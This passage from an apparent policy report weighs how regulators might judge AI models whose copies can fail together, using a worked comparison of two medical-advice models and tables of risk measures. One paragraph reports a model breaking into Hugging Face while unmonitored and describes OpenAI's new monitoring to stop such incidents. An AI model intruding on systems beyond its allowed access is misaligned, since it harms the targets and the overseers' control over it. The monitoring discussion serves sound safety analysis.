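| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not counted | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Not counted | Only if one fault counts as one incident |
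| EU AI Act and Code | Probability and severity, with no formula | No fixed size | Part of a model's reach | No measure |
| Anthropic | Weighed against benefits, with no number | Described in words | Only as heavy reliance, in one threshold | No measure |
| Google DeepMind | "Expected impact", with no number | Described in words | "Scope of the deployment" | No measure |
| OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Not counted | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not counted | No measure |

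Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would score 51% overall, but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

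These scores reflect what companies had promised in writing by December 2025, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. Some criteria require judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. But the missing risk tolerances matter for shared failure. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state a tolerance as a probability and a severity, such as a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths. Each tolerance stated this way is one point on an F-N line, so several would give most of the line.

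### Two models to choose between

Suppose a regulator must choose between two models that do the same job equally well, each with 20 million users. Model A's wrong medical advice causes an average of ten deaths a year, through unrelated errors that each kill one person. Model B causes an average of four such deaths a year, but it also has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a shared failure in which wrong medical advice kills 1,000 people.

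Current rules would probably let a developer release either model. Wrong advice is not among the kinds of conduct listed in California's SB 53. Neither model would necessarily reach any of Google DeepMind's capability levels, and B's disaster is too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If B's shared failure were instead a cyberattack that the copies carried out without human oversight, its 1,000 deaths would be 20 times SB 53's threshold. The developer would have to explain in its framework how it manages that risk, but could still release B.

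### The verdict under each view

**Average harm.** B is expected to cause 4 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 5 deaths a year, half as many as A. In 999 years out of 1,000, B causes about six fewer deaths than A. Developers replace models within months, so B would very probably be withdrawn before its shared failure happened. A regulator who counts every life equally should choose B.

That verdict could change if the shared failure did further damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals so that other patients died too. The averages would be equal if the total toll reached 6,000 deaths, because 4 + 0.001 × 6,000 = 10. The regulator would therefore need to know whether 1,000 direct deaths could lead to another 5,000.

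**The spread of harm.** The power formula raises each death toll to a power γ. A scores 10 whatever γ is, because each of its accidents kills one person. B scores 4 + 0.001 × 1,000^γ. The scores are equal when γ is about 1.26, so someone only mildly averse to catastrophe, with a γ below that, would still choose B. If γ is 2, B scores 1,004, about 100 times worse than A.

B also has the lower one-in-200-year value at risk. The yearly number of unrelated deaths follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent rare events. A has a 0.72% chance of more than 18 deaths and a 0.35% chance of more than 19, so its value at risk is 19. B has a 0.91% chance of more than nine deaths and a 0.38% chance of more than ten, both including the 0.1% chance of the shared failure, so its value at risk is ten. The shared failure hardly affects this figure because it is rarer than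 one year in 200.

Expected shortfall over the worst 0.5% of years gives the opposite answer. For A, years with 20 or more deaths make up 0.35% of all years and average 20.8 deaths. Years with 19 deaths fill the remaining 0.15%:

Expected shortfall of A = (0.35 × 20.8 + 0.15 × 19)/0.5 = about 20

For B, one in five of the worst years has the shared failure and about 1,004 deaths. The other four average about 11:

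Expected shortfall of B = (1/5) × 1,004 + (4/5) × 11 = about 210

B fails the Dutch F-N line by a wide margin. The line allows an accident that kills 1,000 or more people at most once in a billion years, and B's shared failure is a million times more frequent. A passes, as long as each death counts as a separate accident. Both models meet the Dutch limit on individual risk, which is one in a million a year. Among 20 million users, each person's yearly chance of dying is one in two million with A and one in four million with B. If the same number of deaths occurred among only two million users, both models would exceed the individual limit.

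**Insurance.** At $8 million per death, A's expected claims are $80 million a year and its one-in-200-year loss is $152 million. For B, the figures are $40 million and $80 million. If investors again want 10% a year on the capital that covers the gap between expected claims and that loss, the premium is about $87 million for A and $44 million for B. But B's shared failure would create $8 billion in claims, and an insurer with $80 million available could pay only 1%.

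An insurer that held enough capital to cover the expected shortfall would charge about $88 million for A and $204 million for B. A regulator could go further and require cover for the whole shared loss. B would fail that rule today, because Trout expects nobody to sell much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover for AI. A's bad years would fit within that limit.

**Limiting the reach of one fault.** B fails the airliner rule because a single fault can kill two or more people, and the one-in-1,000 figure doesn't change that. A passes only if the developer can show that no fault in the model could cause many of the ten deaths. In practice, engineers would probably look for a way to contain B's shared failure rather than settle for A, since B is safer in every other respect.

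### Limiting the shared failure to a tenth of the users

There are two ways to keep B's shared failure from reaching more than a tenth of its users. A barrier outside the model, such as a separate program that checks doses, could stop the failure after 100 deaths. Or the regulator could divide the users among ten different models, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a shared failure that kills 100 people.

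| | A | B | B with a barrier | B's users split among ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a shared failure | None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Deaths in a shared failure | None | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean deaths a year | 10 | 5 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Value at risk, one year in 200 | 19 | 10 | 10 | 104 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.5% of years | about 20 | about 210 | about 30 | about 106 |
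| Dutch F-N line | Passes | 1 million times over | 10,000 times over | about 100,000 times over |
| Single-failure rule | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The barrier reduces every measure except value at risk, which stays at ten. Splitting the users halves the expected shortfall but raises value at risk tenfold, because shared failures become common enough to affect a one-in-200-year figure.

Even with the barrier, B is worse than A by expected shortfall. The two would be about equal if the barrier stopped the failure after 53 deaths, roughly 5% of the original toll. The barrier would have to stop it by the ninth death to satisfy the Dutch line, which starts at ten, and by the first to satisfy the single-failure rule.

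A fast alarm might do better than a fixed cap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, using about 20% more computing. If B's 1,000 deaths were spread evenly over a day and the developer stopped the model after 30 minutes, about 21 people would die. B's expected shortfall would fall to about 14, below A's. But OpenAI designed this monitoring after a security breach, and it might not detect bad medical advice. It also has to be switched on, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

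If the barrier failed once in 100 times, independently of the fault, B's expected shortfall would rise only from about 30 to 31. If the fault also disabled the barrier, it would return to 210. The regulator should therefore worry more about whether the barrier can fail from the same cause as the model than about whether it is perfect.

### Changing the one-in-1,000 figure

All the calculations for B depend on the yearly chance of its shared failure, which is the figure hardest to estimate from tests. The next table shows how B's results change as that chance changes. For comparison, A's mean is 10, its value at risk is 19 and its expected shortfall is about 20.

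| Yearly chance of B's shared failure | Mean | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 1,004 | about 1,006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 10 | about 210 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 10 | about 31 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.01 | 10 | about 13 |

A is better on all three measures if the estimate is one in 100, and B is better on all three if it is one in 100,000. Between those figures, the choice depends on the measure. Revising the estimate from one in 199 to one in 201 cuts B's value at risk from 1,000 to 14, so a developer whose model was near that boundary would have a strong reason to argue for a slightly lower estimate.

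The next table shows how many independent years without a shared failure would support each verdict with 95% confidence, based on the rule of three.

| Rule | B wins or passes if the yearly chance is below | Years without a shared failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 167 | 500 |
| Value at risk | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| Expected shortfall | about 1 in 21,000 | about 63,000 |
| Power formula, γ = 2 | about 1 in 167,000 | 500,000 |
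| Dutch F-N line | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Single-failure rule | Never | None, since no probability is enough |

Even the regulator who looks only at averages needs 500 years of evidence to be confident that B is better. Simulated years could replace real ones only if the simulations include whatever would trigger the failure. After 300 simulated years without a failure, the evaluators could say only that the yearly chance is probably below one in 100. A regulator who assumed the highest failure rate consistent with that result would choose A under every rule in the table.

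A defender of averages would object to assuming the worst, because the expected toll depends on the best estimate of the chance, not on its upper limit. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 90% probability that the chance is one in 100,000 and a 10% probability that it is one in 100. The average is about one in 1,000, and B's expected toll is still about five deaths. The regulator can choose without knowing which figure is right. But the result depends almost entirely on the evaluators' judgement that the higher figure has a 10% probability. If that probability were 70%, B's expected toll would be about 11 deaths and A would be the better choice.

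The single-failure rule avoids this problem, but it would reject B even if the shared failure had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a year. The regulator would then accept six more deaths a year to avoid an expected toll of one death every million years. Such a strict rule is easiest to defend when requiring a barrier sacrifices little, or when nobody can tell whether the chance is closer to one in 100 or one in a billion.

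### What a release file would have to report

A regulator could apply any of these rules only if the developer supplied the right figures before release. Each row of the next table is an entry in a release file, the set of documents a developer would submit with a model.

| Entry | Rules that need it | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Users, copies and hours of use, by type of work | Mean, individual risk | Sales plans, records of earlier models |
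| Harm per use, with a range of uncertainty | Mean, individual risk | Tests on realistic tasks, small trials |
| A list of possible shared failures, with the yearly chance and toll of each | F-N line, value at risk, expected shortfall, insurance | Simulated shocks, past incidents, expert estimates |
| How often copies fail together on the same task and in different contexts | All measures of spread | Repeated runs, records of how often copies get similar inputs |
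| Every single fault that could kill two or more people, and what would stop it | Single-failure rule | Design reviews, tests of each barrier |
| Time needed to notice a failure, stop it and repair the damage | Staged release, caps on users | Drills with the staff who would respond |
| Who would pay for the largest shared failure, and up to what sum | Insurance | Policies, including their exclusions |

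The third entry, a list of shared failures like an insurer's catalogue of hurricanes, is the most useful. A regulator could use it to calculate the mean, draw the F-N curve and find the expected shortfall, and could redo all three after changing any estimate. The developer should therefore submit the list, not just a score, and should label each probability as measured, simulated or a judgement. Without those labels, the regulator couldn't tell a guess of one in 1,000 from a result based on thousands of simulated years.

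Developers should also state in the list which other models could fail from the same cause. Only the regulator would see every developer's file, so it would have to compare the lists.

Developers already publish parts of such a file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the models' capabilities, safeguards, threat models and use inside the company. OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated internal use and a section on unintended communication between agents, which is one way for a fault to spread. Anthropic's Risk Reports must describe each threat, the safeguards against it and the remaining risk. A developer could add the results of repeated runs to any of these documents with little extra work, but would need new tests to estimate how often outside shocks make many copies fail.

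Someone other than the developer would have to check the figures. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A release file would also contain secrets, because attackers could learn from a list of shared failures how to cause them. The developer could give the regulator the full list and publish only summary figures, such as the F-N curve and the expected shortfall, with the reviewer's opinion of them.

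The developer would also have to update the file after some changes that leave the model's weights the same. If B had ten times as many users, its shared failure might kill 10,000 people instead of 1,000. A new data file, a change to the system prompt or a cut in support staff could also change the figures, as the failures at CrowdStrike, Anthropic and Waymo suggest. The file could set limits, such as a maximum number of users per support worker, and require a new review before the developer exceeds one.
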